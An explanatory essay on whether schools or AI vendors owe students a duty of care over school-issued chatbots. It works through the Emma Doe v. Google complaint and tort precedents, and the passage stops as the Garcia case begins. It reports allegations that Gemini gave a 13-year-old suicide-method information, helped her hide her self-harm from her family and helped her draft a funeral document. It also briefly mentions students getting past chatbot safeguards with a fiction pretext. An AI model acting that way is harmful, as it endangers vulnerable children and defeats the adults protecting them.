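# Who owes students a duty of care when schools give them AI chatbots

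## How AI chatbots reach children at school, and the first case about it

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming someone. In special relationships, such as the one between a school and its students, one party must also take reasonable care to protect the other from harm. Schools have long owed students this duty on playgrounds and field trips. They now also issue laptops and logins that let children use AI chatbots, programs that reply to typed messages in ordinary language and will discuss schoolwork or any other subject. American courts are only beginning to consider whether the school that supplied the laptop or the company that designed the chatbot is liable when such a conversation harms a child.

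The most widely used student laptop is the Chromebook, a low-cost machine that runs Google's software. About 80% of US classrooms use Chromebooks, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026). More than 150 million students worldwide use Google products at school, according to parents from eight states who sued the company in December 2026 to get its AI out of schools. Both numbers measure the reach of Google's laptops and apps, so they are weak evidence of how many students talk to an AI on a school account (a login that the school issues and manages). That number must be smaller, since some schools switch chatbots off. It is also hard to define, because a student who looks up the causes of the First World War and reads a machine-written summary at the top of the results has used AI without opening a chatbot.

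### Who controls the product and who can see the conversation

An AI model reaches a child at school through several parties. The model developer trains the model, the large program that produces the text, and decides when to release new versions. Its training choices affect how the model tends to respond to a child in distress. The vendor supplies the finished product to the school. Google is both, since it trains the Gemini models and sells the school software that runs on them. Other vendors pay to use a developer's model and add their own instructions and filters.

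The vendor decides where the AI appears, whether it is on by default, and which safeguards it has. A safeguard is any feature meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a refusal, a referral to a crisis line, an age setting, a time limit or an alert to an adult. The vendor also decides what record of a conversation others can open. The vendor itself can in principle read every word, because the conversation runs through its servers, though privacy law and its contracts may restrict what it keeps or lets its staff read.

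A school district is the US public body that runs a group of schools and buys their technology. A district administrator can switch Google services such as YouTube and Gemini on or off for different grades, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). District administrators have complained that they could not switch off the AI inside Google Search. What a district can see depends on the records the vendor provides and on any monitoring software the district has bought.

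Teachers control assignments and can watch students' screens during a lesson. In August 2026, a social studies teacher at Plymouth High School in Ohio supervised students as they used the Gemini app for the first time, a scene that accompanies Jiang's (2026) report, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*. When students take the same laptops home, they decide what to type and for how long, without a teacher there. They usually need the laptops for schoolwork.

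Parents have the least control. They did not choose the product and do not administer the account, and the vendor may never have asked their permission. In a 2025 privacy suit over school Chromebooks, Google argued that it did not need parents' consent to collect students' data because it had the schools' consent, as MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025) reported. To see what a child has been writing, a parent may have to log in as the child.

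The company controls the conversation but has never met the child, and the parents and teachers who know the child may not know that the conversation exists. Much of the disagreement about liability is over how much weight to give each of these facts.

### Four kinds of product

A general chatbot on a school account is close to the product that adults use. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested the school edition of Gemini and found it to be the consumer version with features added to comply with school privacy laws. Administrators can mark groups of students as under 18, which applies some content filters. The filters don't adjust for each student's age, so a sixth grader and a high school senior in such groups get the same responses. Google also offers Gemini inside Google Classroom, which many teachers use to hand out and collect work. It opened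 that feature to students under 18 in August 2026. Common Sense Media noted that the feature was available to them only in schools that had already given students access to the Gemini app or a companion product, Gemini Notebook.

A purpose-built tutor has a narrower job than a general chatbot. Khan Academy, a nonprofit known for its free video lessons, launched a tutor called Khanmigo in 2023 using a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It designed Khanmigo to lead students through a problem without giving them the answer. A narrow purpose makes some safeguards easier to adopt. A vendor that sells algebra help loses little by cutting off a long midnight conversation about despair, whereas people come to a general chatbot to talk about whatever is on their minds. But these tutors also add a vendor between the model's developer and the school. When a tutor gives a dangerous answer, the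 fault may lie in the developer's model or in the instructions the vendor added, and a family without access to either will struggle to tell which.

AI built into search or documents reaches students who never looked for it. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) describes two such features in Google Search: AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the results, and AI Mode, a chatbot-like tool inside the search page. Common Sense Media rated both "Unacceptable" for young users in July 2026. Google told PBS News that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses in the nonprofit's report. According to The Next Web, Google made AI Mode available to everyone at launch, including education accounts, although it restricts the underlying Gemini models by age in its other products. A school that wanted students to have a search engine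 therefore gave them a chatbot as well. Google made this link explicit in November 2026, with a policy that schools could have Search only if they also accepted AI features. The policy drew the protests pictured in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026).

Monitoring software scans what students type on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of danger. It is separate from the chatbots, often made by a different company, and does not converse with students. Districts buy it for the same accounts on which the chatbots run, so a student may be typing into one company's product while another company's product checks for warning signs, and the school is a customer of both.

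### What a plaintiff must prove, and who else can enforce the rules

Most claims over injuries to children at school are for negligence, the legal term for carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff (the person suing) must prove four elements.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. A judge usually decides this, and a defendant who owed no duty wins however careless it was.
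- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person or company would have done in its place. How likely the harm was, how serious it would be and what a precaution would have cost all count.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was close enough to the breach that holding the defendant responsible is fair. Courts often put the second half in terms of foreseeability: was this the sort of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place?
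- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law compensates. A near miss that leaves no injury behind is not enough.

Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in chatbot cases. Adolescents become depressed for many reasons, and a child who is already unwell may talk to a chatbot more as a result. A long record of messages can show that the conversations and the decline happened together, but expert witnesses will disagree about which caused the other.

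Strict liability, a form of product liability, makes makers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. A design defect is a fault in the design of every unit of a product, as opposed to a flaw in one unit. California courts find a design defect where a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or where the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. A claim for failure to warn instead argues that the product was unsafe because nobody told users or buyers about its risks. The jury in a strict liability case looks mainly at the product, rather than at what the company knew and did, as it would in a negligence case. But strict liability applies only to products, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot, or the text it generates,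 counts as one.

Negligence and product liability are both parts of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The injured person enforces tort law, usually by suing for money after the injury. Under contract law, a district that bought a chatbot can enforce the vendor's promises, but a student or parent who signed nothing generally cannot, unless the contract was meant to benefit them.

Regulation can apply before anyone is hurt, and a public agency normally enforces it. Parents cannot sue under either of the two main federal privacy laws for schoolchildren. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and the Department of Education enforces the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). Some newer statutes combine regulation with a right to sue. heise online's *Delusional relationship with AI chatbot* notes that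 California's law on companion chatbots has required protective measures from providers since the start of 2026. The law also lets an injured person sue over a violation.

### Emma Doe v. Google

On November 2, 2026, a couple from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, over what had happened to their 13-year-old daughter, called Emma Doe in the court papers. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes the suit as the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI built into Chromebooks. Families had already brought several suits over chatbots and teenage suicide, but the school's involvement is new. The earlier suits include one against OpenAI by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine and a group that Google and the startup Character.AI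 agreed in January 2026 to settle. Almost everything publicly known about Emma comes from her family's complaint and their lawyers, and no court had ruled on any of it by early November.

Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search. She came across AI Mode there in the fall of 2025 and at first asked it mostly about schoolwork, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Reuters account of the complaint. Her heavy use began in December, the month Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Flash. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with AI Mode, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), which draws on the complaint. Many were about anxiety, depression and suicide, according to the Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's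 Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026).

The parents say their daughter was a straight-A student and Girl Scout with no history of mental illness, and that over these months she became convinced she had several severe psychological disorders. They allege that Gemini gave her information when she asked about ways to end her life, and advised her on hiding her distress and self-harm from her family and friends. On February 13 she started a Google document titled "Funeral", and she worked on it with the chatbot's help for the next month. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the page on which one of the family's two law firms presents the case, quotes a message in which she asked the chatbot "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions".

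On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged the document and sent a crisis alert. Emma's mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and watched her daughter type a suicide note. Emma's father, who was at home, intervened, and Emma survived. Her parents took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now sees a therapist every week. They say they had not known until then that she had access to Google's AI, and that no Google product ever raised an alert.

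Accounts differ on how the warning reached the parents. Agence France-Presse and the New York Times both reported that the school contacted them, according to the Times with a message that Emma was in "imminent danger". According to the lawyers' press release, a former counselor alerted them. The counselor had left the school nine months earlier but was still receiving its alerts because someone had misconfigured the software. Both accounts could be true if the counselor passed the alert to the school, or if the press treated the counselor as the school. The difference matters legally because, if the lawyers are right, the one safeguard that worked did so partly by luck, and the weak point was in a system that the school and its monitoring vendor ran without Google's involvement.

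The family sued Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc., but not the school, the district or the maker of the monitoring software. Plaintiffs may choose whom to sue, so the omission doesn't show whether the school was also at fault. The school's role could still come up at trial, because a negligence defendant in California can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to someone the plaintiff didn't sue. That would reduce the share of the damages for pain and suffering that the defendant pays. Google could argue that the school gave Emma the laptop and left Search switched on.

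The complaint contains eight claims. Two are strict liability claims, for design defect and failure to warn. Three are negligence claims, for careless design, careless failure to warn, and general negligence. The other three are fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress, and violation of California's companion chatbot law. The family wants damages and an injunction, a court order that would require Google to change its conduct.

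The parents make overlapping claims because each would fail under different conditions. If a court holds that AI Mode is not a product, the strict liability claims fail but the negligence claim survives. The companion chatbot claim depends on whether a tool inside a search engine fits the statute's definition, which covers systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Google can argue that it built a search tool, while the parents can point to thousands of messages a month.

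The parents' negligence claims rely heavily on what Google's leaders knew. The parents allege that chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin ordered Gemini integrated throughout the company's products, and that the company rushed out Gemini 3 Flash months early. They also cite tests by KORA, an independent research group. By the parents' account, the model scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor in these tests and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately 7% of the time. Scores that low would be good evidence that the model was dangerous. But unless Google had them, or similar results of its own, while there was still time to act, they would not be evidence that it knew of the danger.

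Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported that Google removed the case from state court to federal court on November 4. (The family's lawyers, who announced the suit that day, also give it as the filing date.) A federal court still applies state law to claims like these, but removal doesn't settle which state's law applies. Google is a California company, while Emma lives and goes to school in North Carolina, where a statute bars strict liability in product liability suits. If the court applied North Carolina law, it would probably dismiss two of the eight claims without examining the chatbot.

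Google has so far said little about the substance of the claims. A spokesman, Jose Castaneda, said the company was reviewing them and took them very seriously. Google says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them, and that it worked with medical and academic experts on features that direct young users to urgent support. In spring 2026 it also announced that its Gemini chatbot would direct users to a support hotline when a conversation suggested a possible crisis. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes this change alongside the growing number of lawsuits. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, responded that any existing safeguards were plainly insufficient because Emma was able to keep going back "over and over and over again".

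Both sides' accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A chatbot can show a hotline number and then carry on with the subject, and the family's lawyers selected the excerpts that are public. The full record, which is not public, would show whether referrals appeared, how often, and what Gemini wrote after them. The parents allege that Google withholds such records for student accounts from schools and families, although it gives ordinary account holders complete transcripts of their own chats.

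## The case for holding the school responsible

Emma Doe's parents sued Google but not her school. The argument for suing a school in that position starts with how little choice families have. State law requires children to attend school. The school takes custody of them for the day, picks the software, issues the account and the laptop, and assigns work that requires all three. On this argument, a school that chooses a tool for a child should be responsible for that choice.

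Courts accepted much of this reasoning before chatbots existed. A California school district appealed a jury verdict over bullying, arguing that its staff had no mandatory duty to protect students from one another. The appeal court disagreed, according to *California Court Finds School District Liable for Failure to Protect Student*, a note on the case by the law firm AALRR. The court reasoned that because attendance is mandatory and staff control the students, staff must take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, even when another student causes it.

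### Why schools owe students more than strangers do

Schools have a legal duty to help a child in danger, though a stranger usually does not. The oldest explanation is that schools stand in loco parentis, or "in the place of a parent". In *Mirand v. City of New York* (1994), a leading statement of the idea, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a school that takes physical custody of students effectively takes the place of their parents. It must therefore supervise them as "a parent of ordinary prudence" would in comparable circumstances.

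The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, explains the duty differently. Its Restatements summarize US common law, and courts often follow them, though they don't have to. Section 40 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists special relationships in which one party owes the other reasonable care "with regard to risks that arise within the scope of the relationship". The list includes school and student, innkeeper and guest, and employer and employee. A school's duty covers dangers it did nothing to create, including those from outsiders or from the student. According to the Institute's commentary, the scope of the relationship is generally limited by place and time.

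This limit matters a lot when students take school laptops home every afternoon. In *AI Goes to School*, an article on monitoring software, Krent, Etchingham and colleagues (2019) find that US courts have been moving from custody to the special relationship as the basis of the duty. Custody ends when the student leaves, but the relationship can continue, and some courts have held schools responsible for injuries far from the premises. The Institute's wording allows either result, since lawyers can argue that homework on a school account falls within the relationship wherever the student does it.

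On either theory, the school owes only reasonable supervision. Schools are "not insurers of safety", as the New York Court of Appeals put it, because nobody can watch every student all the time. A family therefore has to show what a careful school would have done differently, such as turning a chatbot off for younger grades or telling parents it was on.

### What the school had to know

*Mirand* shows how much warning a school needs before it can be held liable. In September 1982 Virna Mirand, a student at a Bronx high school, accidentally bumped into another student, who tried to kick her and threatened to kill her. Virna went to the security office and found nobody there. She testified that she told an art teacher about the threat, then went back to the office and again found nobody. About half an hour later the other student struck Virna with a hammer outside the main entrance. When Virna's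 sister tried to seize the hammer, the attacker's brother stabbed her through the wrist. The school had 13 trained safety officers and a plan for guarding the exits, but no officer was present. A jury awarded the sisters $800,000. The trial judge threw out the verdict, partly on the ground that the school had no notice of a specific danger, but the higher courts restored it.

New York State courts still apply the rule from that case. When one student injures another, the family must show that the school had "sufficiently specific knowledge or notice" of the dangerous conduct, so that it could reasonably have anticipated what happened. This is hard to prove. In *Brandy B. v Eden Central School District* (2010), an 11-year-old boy allegedly sexually assaulted a five-year-old girl on a school bus. The boy had a record of aggression, threats with weapons and fire setting, and the girl's mother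 had already complained to the driver about him. The New York Court of Appeals held that none of this gave the district specific enough notice of a sexual assault.

If courts treat a chatbot like a dangerous classmate, most families will struggle to prove that the school had notice of the danger. Schools have heard general warnings. *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that before the 2025 school year, companies selling software to monitor AI chats told educators that chatbots could lead students to self-harm. One company said the risks could "literally be deadly". But these companies profit from alarm, and a warning about chatbots in general is even less specific than the boy's record was.

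The family's best reply is that a chatbot is more like playground equipment than like a classmate. A public school has to admit the students in its area and can't test them for violence first, but it chooses its software and can try it out and read safety reviews before giving it to children. For equipment, the natural question is whether a prudent parent would have let a child of that age use it in that way. In *Palopoli v Sewanhaka Central High School District* (2018), New York State judges imagined this parent as someone "armed with the same information" as the school. This helps the family, because a district has the vendor's documentation and the administrator's settings, which real parents rarely see. It also gives a reasonable defense to a district that received reassuring documents and had no reason to doubt them.

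Some lawyers now see the decision to give students access as the main source of risk. Two lawyers at the US law firm Wilson Elser and Jill Coleman, founder of the Digital Childhood Council, made this case in *Business Insurance* in June 2026. According to the firm's summary (Wilson Elser, 2026), they argue that generative AI strains the established law on supervision because, unlike older rule-based software, its output is hard to predict, trace or explain. They advise schools to consider whether granting access could withstand foreseeable legal challenges, and suggest that pausing access may be the most prudent course until the law, contracts and insurance are clearer.

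This is advice on how to avoid being sued, not a prediction that schools would lose. The unpredictability the lawyers describe could help either side. A school can argue that it had no way to anticipate the particular reply that hurt a student, while the family can answer that a careful parent doesn't give a child something whose replies nobody can anticipate.

Professional advice also affects what counts as reasonable, since courts look at what careful institutions do. United Educators, which insures schools and colleges, publishes a checklist that covers whether trained counselors receive the concerns that AI tools flag and whether the institution has documented who is responsible for what. A district that never checked these things would be easier to portray as careless.

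### When staff know that a student is suicidal

Courts are more willing to find that a school should have acted when its staff knew of a danger to a particular student. Nicole Eisel was a 13-year-old middle school student in Montgomery County, Maryland. In the week before her death in November 1988, she told several friends that she intended to kill herself. According to her father's complaint, some of them told their school counselor, who told Nicole's counselor. Both counselors questioned Nicole, who denied having said it, and they did not tell her parents or the school's administrators. She died on a school holiday, in a public park some distance from the school, in an apparent murder-suicide pact with a girl from another school.

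Nicole Eisel's father sued, and the trial judge ended the case, ruling that the counselors had no duty to intervene. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), the Supreme Court of Maryland reversed that decision. It held that school counselors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are on notice of a student's suicidal intent. The court gave the most weight to foreseeability, and on the facts alleged, the counselors had direct evidence of Nicole's intent. Her denial didn't settle the matter, since adolescents are more likely to confide in friends than in adults at school. The court also cited a 1986 state law that put schools at the forefront of preventing youth suicide. It then weighed the possible death of a child against the burden on the counselors, which here was a telephone call to her father.

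The ruling established a duty but left it to a later trial to decide whether the counselors had breached it, and they disputed that anyone had warned them. Two of the seven judges agreed only with the result and worried that the majority had explained the duty too broadly. The majority also relied on the counselors' job description and training in suicide prevention, so it isn't clear that a math teacher or a technician who manages student accounts would have the same duty.

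According to Education Week (1994), no court had previously found such a duty for school counselors, and counselors and school psychologists feared that more liability would follow. Not all courts have agreed with Maryland's. The American School Counselor Association's *Suicide* discusses *Rogers v. Christina School District* alongside *Eisel*. In *Rogers*, Delaware's highest court declined in 2013 to recognize a general duty to prevent suicides away from school, but it let the family sue because the school had allegedly broken a state requirement to notify parents.

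A counselor who hears from classmates that a student is telling a chatbot she wants to die is in almost the same position as Nicole's counselors in *Eisel*. It should make no difference that the student confided in software. But the vendor's servers may hold months of such messages that no one at the school has read, and the decision imposes no duty to look for them. *Eisel* therefore helps families most when someone at the school learned of the danger and kept quiet.

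### When an outside company does the teaching

American and English courts both start from the rule that a school isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness if the school itself was careful. A non-delegable duty is an exception. A school with such a duty can hand the work to someone else, but it stays liable if that person is careless. If schools owed this kind of duty when they use AI tutors, a family could win against a school by proving that the vendor was careless, even if the school had done nothing wrong.

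The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. A contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The lower courts struck out the claim that the council owed the child a non-delegable duty. According to UKSC Blog, one appeal judge feared a "chilling effect" on schools' willingness to offer activities their own staff couldn't provide. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the claim. It held that the council would be liable if the swimming teacher or the lifeguard had been careless, and sent the case back to determine whether they had been.

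Lady Hale, one of the judges, imagined three girls hurt by careless instructors in school swimming lessons. Amelia attends an expensive private school and can sue it under her parents' contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is liable for their mistakes. Clara attends a small state-funded school that hires an outside company. Without a non-delegable duty, only Clara would be unable to sue her school, and Lady Hale thought ordinary people would find that baffling. The same comparison seems to apply to AI tutors, since a student has no say in whether a teacher, an agency or a piece of software gives the lesson.

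Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, named five features that the relevant cases share. A case involving an AI tutor that a school buys from a vendor would clearly have some of them.

1. The claimant is a child, a patient, or someone else who is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection. Students plainly qualify.
2. The claimant was already in the defendant's custody, charge or care before the careless act, in a relationship that implies a positive duty to protect. Enrollment at a school creates this relationship. Whether a student is still in the school's charge while using the tutor at home is much less certain.
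3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant carries out its duty. A student whose teacher assigns work on an AI tutor has no say in the choice of vendor. A real right to opt out, with another way to do the work, would give the school an argument here.
4. The defendant has delegated part of its own duty to a third party, who now exercises the defendant's custody or care of the claimant and the control that goes with it. A swimming teacher takes charge of the children in the pool. An AI tutor sets problems and decides what to explain next, but it can't keep a student in the room, and often a teacher is still there. An online course with no human teacher comes closer to delegation than a homework helper does.
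5. The third party was careless in the very task that the defendant delegated, and not in some side matter. A vendor might say that it agreed to teach algebra, and that a conversation about suicide had nothing to do with algebra. Lady Hale's answer in the swimming case was that keeping children safe is an essential part of any swimming lesson. By the same logic, a tutor for children should handle a distressed child safely. The family would still have to prove that the vendor was careless, because even a careful vendor's tutor may sometimes give a dangerous reply.

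The condition about custody and control is the hardest to meet, because buying a product may not amount to delegating anything. A school that assigns a textbook, for example, doesn't give the publisher control of the class. Lord Sumption also excluded the zoos, theatres and museums that children visit with school staff, because the school gives them no control over the child. Similarly, in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords held that an employer who bought a tool from a reputable supplier wasn't liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, although employers owe their workers a non-delegable duty of care. Parliament reversed that result ten years later, but only for employees, so the change doesn't cover students.

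*Woodland* is therefore most useful against a school that replaces a teacher with a tutoring program. It helps much less when a student finds a general chatbot inside a search engine, because a school that leaves Google Search switched on hasn't asked Google to teach or look after its students.

American courts are less receptive to the idea that a school's duty of care is non-delegable. Krent and colleagues found one clear case in favor. In 1967, Washington's highest court held that schools could be liable when a referee from an outside association missed an illegal hold that left a wrestler paralyzed. A federal court in Nevada later refused to follow that decision, and a New York court ruled that a district could delegate the care of a disabled student to a private school and a contract nurse. Krent and colleagues concluded that courts were unlikely to find a non-delegable duty for monitoring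 software, largely because schools have little control over how technology companies design and run it.

Lord Sumption reached nearly the opposite view about control. He thought the school's authority over the child was what mattered, even though the school had no control over the contractor or the pool. He drew on Australian cases, including one from 1982 in which the federal government was liable for an injury at a school that New South Wales ran for it, although the federal government couldn't direct the teachers. An American district's argument that it has no control over Google's model would count for much less in England or Australia.

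Even if the school does not owe a non-delegable duty, a family can claim that it chose or supervised its contractor carelessly. The school must take more care when the work is riskier or requires more expertise. A district that gave a chatbot to 11-year-olds without reading a single safety review would have trouble defending that decision. The family would also need to show that the carelessness led to the injury. If the district would have bought the same product after a proper review, its failure to do one did not cause the injury.

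### The same account in three situations

In a supervised lesson, the school clearly has a duty, because the student is in its custody and doing work that a teacher assigned. But the family has to prove that better supervision would have prevented the harm, and New York courts reject claims over accidents that happen too fast for any supervision to stop. New York Appellate Digest's *Supervision of Student Could Not Have Prevented Injury* (2014) reports one such case, in which a student tripped on the straps of his own book bag. A teacher would similarly struggle to prevent one harmful reply on one of thirty screens. The family's case is much stronger if the teacher notices that a student is upset and does nothing, or leaves the class alone with a chatbot for an hour. The harm that Emma Doe's parents describe built up over months, and lessons offer fewer chances for such prolonged conversations.

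If the student uses the same account at home at midnight, the school's strongest precedent is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Stephenson v City of New York* (2012). Two eighth graders fought at school, and the school gave both in-school suspensions and sent them home at different times that day. Two days later, before classes began, one assaulted the other two blocks from the school. The court dismissed the victim's claim because the assault happened outside the "orbit" of the school's authority, even though a lower court, as a penalty for missing records, had ordered that the school be treated as having had notice. The court also held that the school had no duty in those circumstances to tell the boy's mother about the threat.

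A family can answer this in several ways. The New York rule ends the school's duty once a parent is "perfectly free" to take over the child's protection. A parent who can't change the settings on a school account, and may not know that it includes a chatbot, isn't obviously free to do so. New York courts also make an exception when a school releases a student into a foreseeably hazardous setting that it "had a hand in creating", in the words of a decision published by FindLaw. That exception developed around physical dangers near schools, so a judge would have to extend it to a laptop, which a parent can put away. In Maryland, *Eisel* would help the family if staff already knew about the danger. Lord Sumption accepted that a school's duty can extend to other times and places where it carries out its educational functions, which could include homework.

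What the school told parents may also matter. Krent and colleagues describe a Colorado case in which a school told parents first graders weren't allowed to ride bicycles to school, and apparently posted staff outside to enforce the rule. A car hit a first grader who was riding home. The court let the family's claim go ahead because the parents might have relied on the school's precautions. If a district tells parents it has blocked AI chatbots but leaves one running inside a search engine, parents can make the same argument. They might have checked the laptop themselves if the district had said nothing.

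Schools can fairly say that no filter will stop every student. US law requires schools that receive certain federal funding to block obscene pictures, child pornography and pictures harmful to minors, but a school can meet that requirement without restricting written conversations. Courts would ask whether the school's further precautions were reasonable. A student who gets around a sound filter with a trick that nobody at the school had heard of probably has no claim against the school. The claim is stronger if half the eighth grade knows the trick and a teacher has reported it, because the school then knows about the problem and an administrator may be able to fix it in a few minutes.

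In North Carolina, where Emma lives, plaintiffs whose own carelessness contributed to an injury normally recover nothing. Courts there presume that children between 7 and 14 can't be careless in this sense, but a defendant may try to prove otherwise. In the Australian case about the federal government's school, Justice Mason treated students' immaturity and "propensity for mischief" as reasons to give schools a special responsibility for them. On that view, a school should plan for students trying to get around a filter. The school is less responsible when a student gets past the chatbot's own safeguards, for example by claiming that a question is for a short story, because only the vendor or the model developer can fix that weakness.

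### Obstacles to winning and collecting damages

School lawyers have often argued that suicide is a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, so earlier mistakes by others don't count as a legal cause of the death. The Supreme Court of Maryland rejected this argument for students whose counselors knew of the danger. If adults have a duty to try to prevent a suicide, it makes little sense to excuse them because the suicide happened. The defense is stronger where nobody at the school knew, since the Maryland judges relied on the counselors' alleged knowledge.

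Every state has some form of governmental immunity, which bars or limits damages claims against public bodies, including most US public schools. Its main purpose is financial, according to *Judge Stewart F. Hancock on Municipal Liability* (1993), which draws on decisions of New York's highest court. Immunity commonly protects schools from liability for discretionary acts, which involve judgment, but not for ministerial acts, in which an employee only has to carry out a fixed instruction. Federal courts apply a similar test to the US government, asking whether the official had a choice and whether that choice involved social, economic or political policy.

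A school board's decision to adopt a chatbot is clearly discretionary, because the board weighs cost, privacy and educational value. But if the board votes to switch AI off for students under 14 and a technician forgets to change the setting, immunity would probably not apply, because the technician had no judgment to exercise. Families will therefore look for a written rule that somebody failed to follow.

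This gives districts a perverse reason to write no rules. A Minnesota appeals court recognized the problem in a school security case and refused to grant a district immunity merely because it had no policy. Some states also make an exception for willful misconduct, and Wisconsin denies immunity when an official ignores a known and compelling danger. The Maryland judges in *Eisel* thought counselors' discretion should affect whether they had acted carelessly but shouldn't excuse them altogether. Even so, immunity remains a standard defense. In a 2023 New York court filing in a sexual assault case, a school's lawyers relied on immunity, lack of notice, and the argument that the attacker's act broke the chain of causation (Trellis, 2023).

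A family blocked by state immunity may sue under federal civil rights law, but it must prove much more than carelessness. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a father severely abused his son, and the social services department failed to step in. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't generally require the government to protect people from private violence. It left exceptions for people in government custody and for dangers that the government created or made worse. Two federal appeals courts then ruled that compulsory schooling doesn't meet the custody exception, because parents remain the primary caretakers. Under those rulings, the school custody that supports a negligence claim in New York isn't enough for a constitutional claim.

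Plaintiffs who get past *DeShaney* usually do so by arguing that officials increased the danger. In 1998, a federal appeals court allowed such a claim after a school suspended a suicidal student and sent him home without notifying his parents, even though its own policy required it to. More recently, a federal court in Pennsylvania let parts of a civil rights suit proceed over the alleged beating of an autistic six-year-old on a school bus, where officials had allegedly ignored warnings about another student. *Another lawsuit filed against makers of ChatGPT* (2025), a page on a tort law blog, notes that decision. A family could argue that a school created a danger by handing out a laptop with a chatbot on it. But courts generally also require conduct that shocks the conscience, and few would say that of a district that used a popular product with its default settings.

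*Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999) concerns Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. A classmate had sexually harassed a fifth grader for months. The Supreme Court held that a school that receives federal money can be liable if it knew of the harassment and its response was deliberately indifferent, meaning clearly unreasonable in the circumstances. The harassment must also be severe enough to deny the victim equal access to education, and the school must have substantial control over the harasser. Most conversations with a chatbot about depression or suicide have nothing to do with sex discrimination, so *Davis* would rarely help students who sue over them. Supporters of school liability argue that it shouldn't block state negligence claims either, because the Court was deciding when schools must pay damages under a federal funding law, and negligence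 requires only a lack of reasonable care.

Families also have to act quickly. New York generally gives them 90 days to serve a notice of claim on a public school district, and California allows six months. Judges can extend these deadlines, and a child's age counts in favor of an extension. But parents who discover a long record of conversations months later may first have to explain the delay.

A family that wins its case may still not recover its full losses. When the court decided *Eisel*, a Maryland school board could claim immunity for anything above the limit of its insurance policy, or above $100,000 if it insured itself. Employees who acted without malice or gross negligence didn't have to pay anything themselves. By comparison, a New York jury awarded $750,000 for the injured hand in *Mirand*. In North Carolina, a public school board gives up its immunity only to the extent that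 it buys liability insurance, so a family could prove its case and still collect nothing from an uninsured board.

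## The case for holding the vendor responsible

Supporters of vendor liability think the company that can fix a chatbot should be held responsible for it. The vendor can change how the chatbot responds to a child who says she wants to die. A school may be able to switch the chatbot off, but it can't change those responses.

The vendor is also better placed than a school district to notice dangerous replies. Suppose a chatbot gives one in every 100,000 conversations with students. A small district might go years without a case, and if one came to light, its staff couldn't tell whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. A vendor that serves thousands of districts might find hundreds of cases on its servers if it looked for them.

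The financial argument for holding vendors responsible draws on older product liability law. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even when nobody can prove carelessness. He reasoned that a manufacturer can guard against some hazards and spread the cost of the rest over all its customers, while an injured person may be ruined. The court adopted this rule, known as strict liability, in 1963. The reasoning fits school chatbots a little less well, because Google gives schools the basic edition of its software for free. But Google also sells them paid editions, and students who grow up with its products may keep using them as adults.

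A family that sues a vendor avoids some of the obstacles to suing a school. A private company has no governmental immunity, and the family usually has years to sue instead of months. However, the vendor doesn't have the school's special relationship with the child, so the family needs another basis for the duty of care.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found a basis for holding a chatbot vendor responsible in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The facts come from his mother's complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

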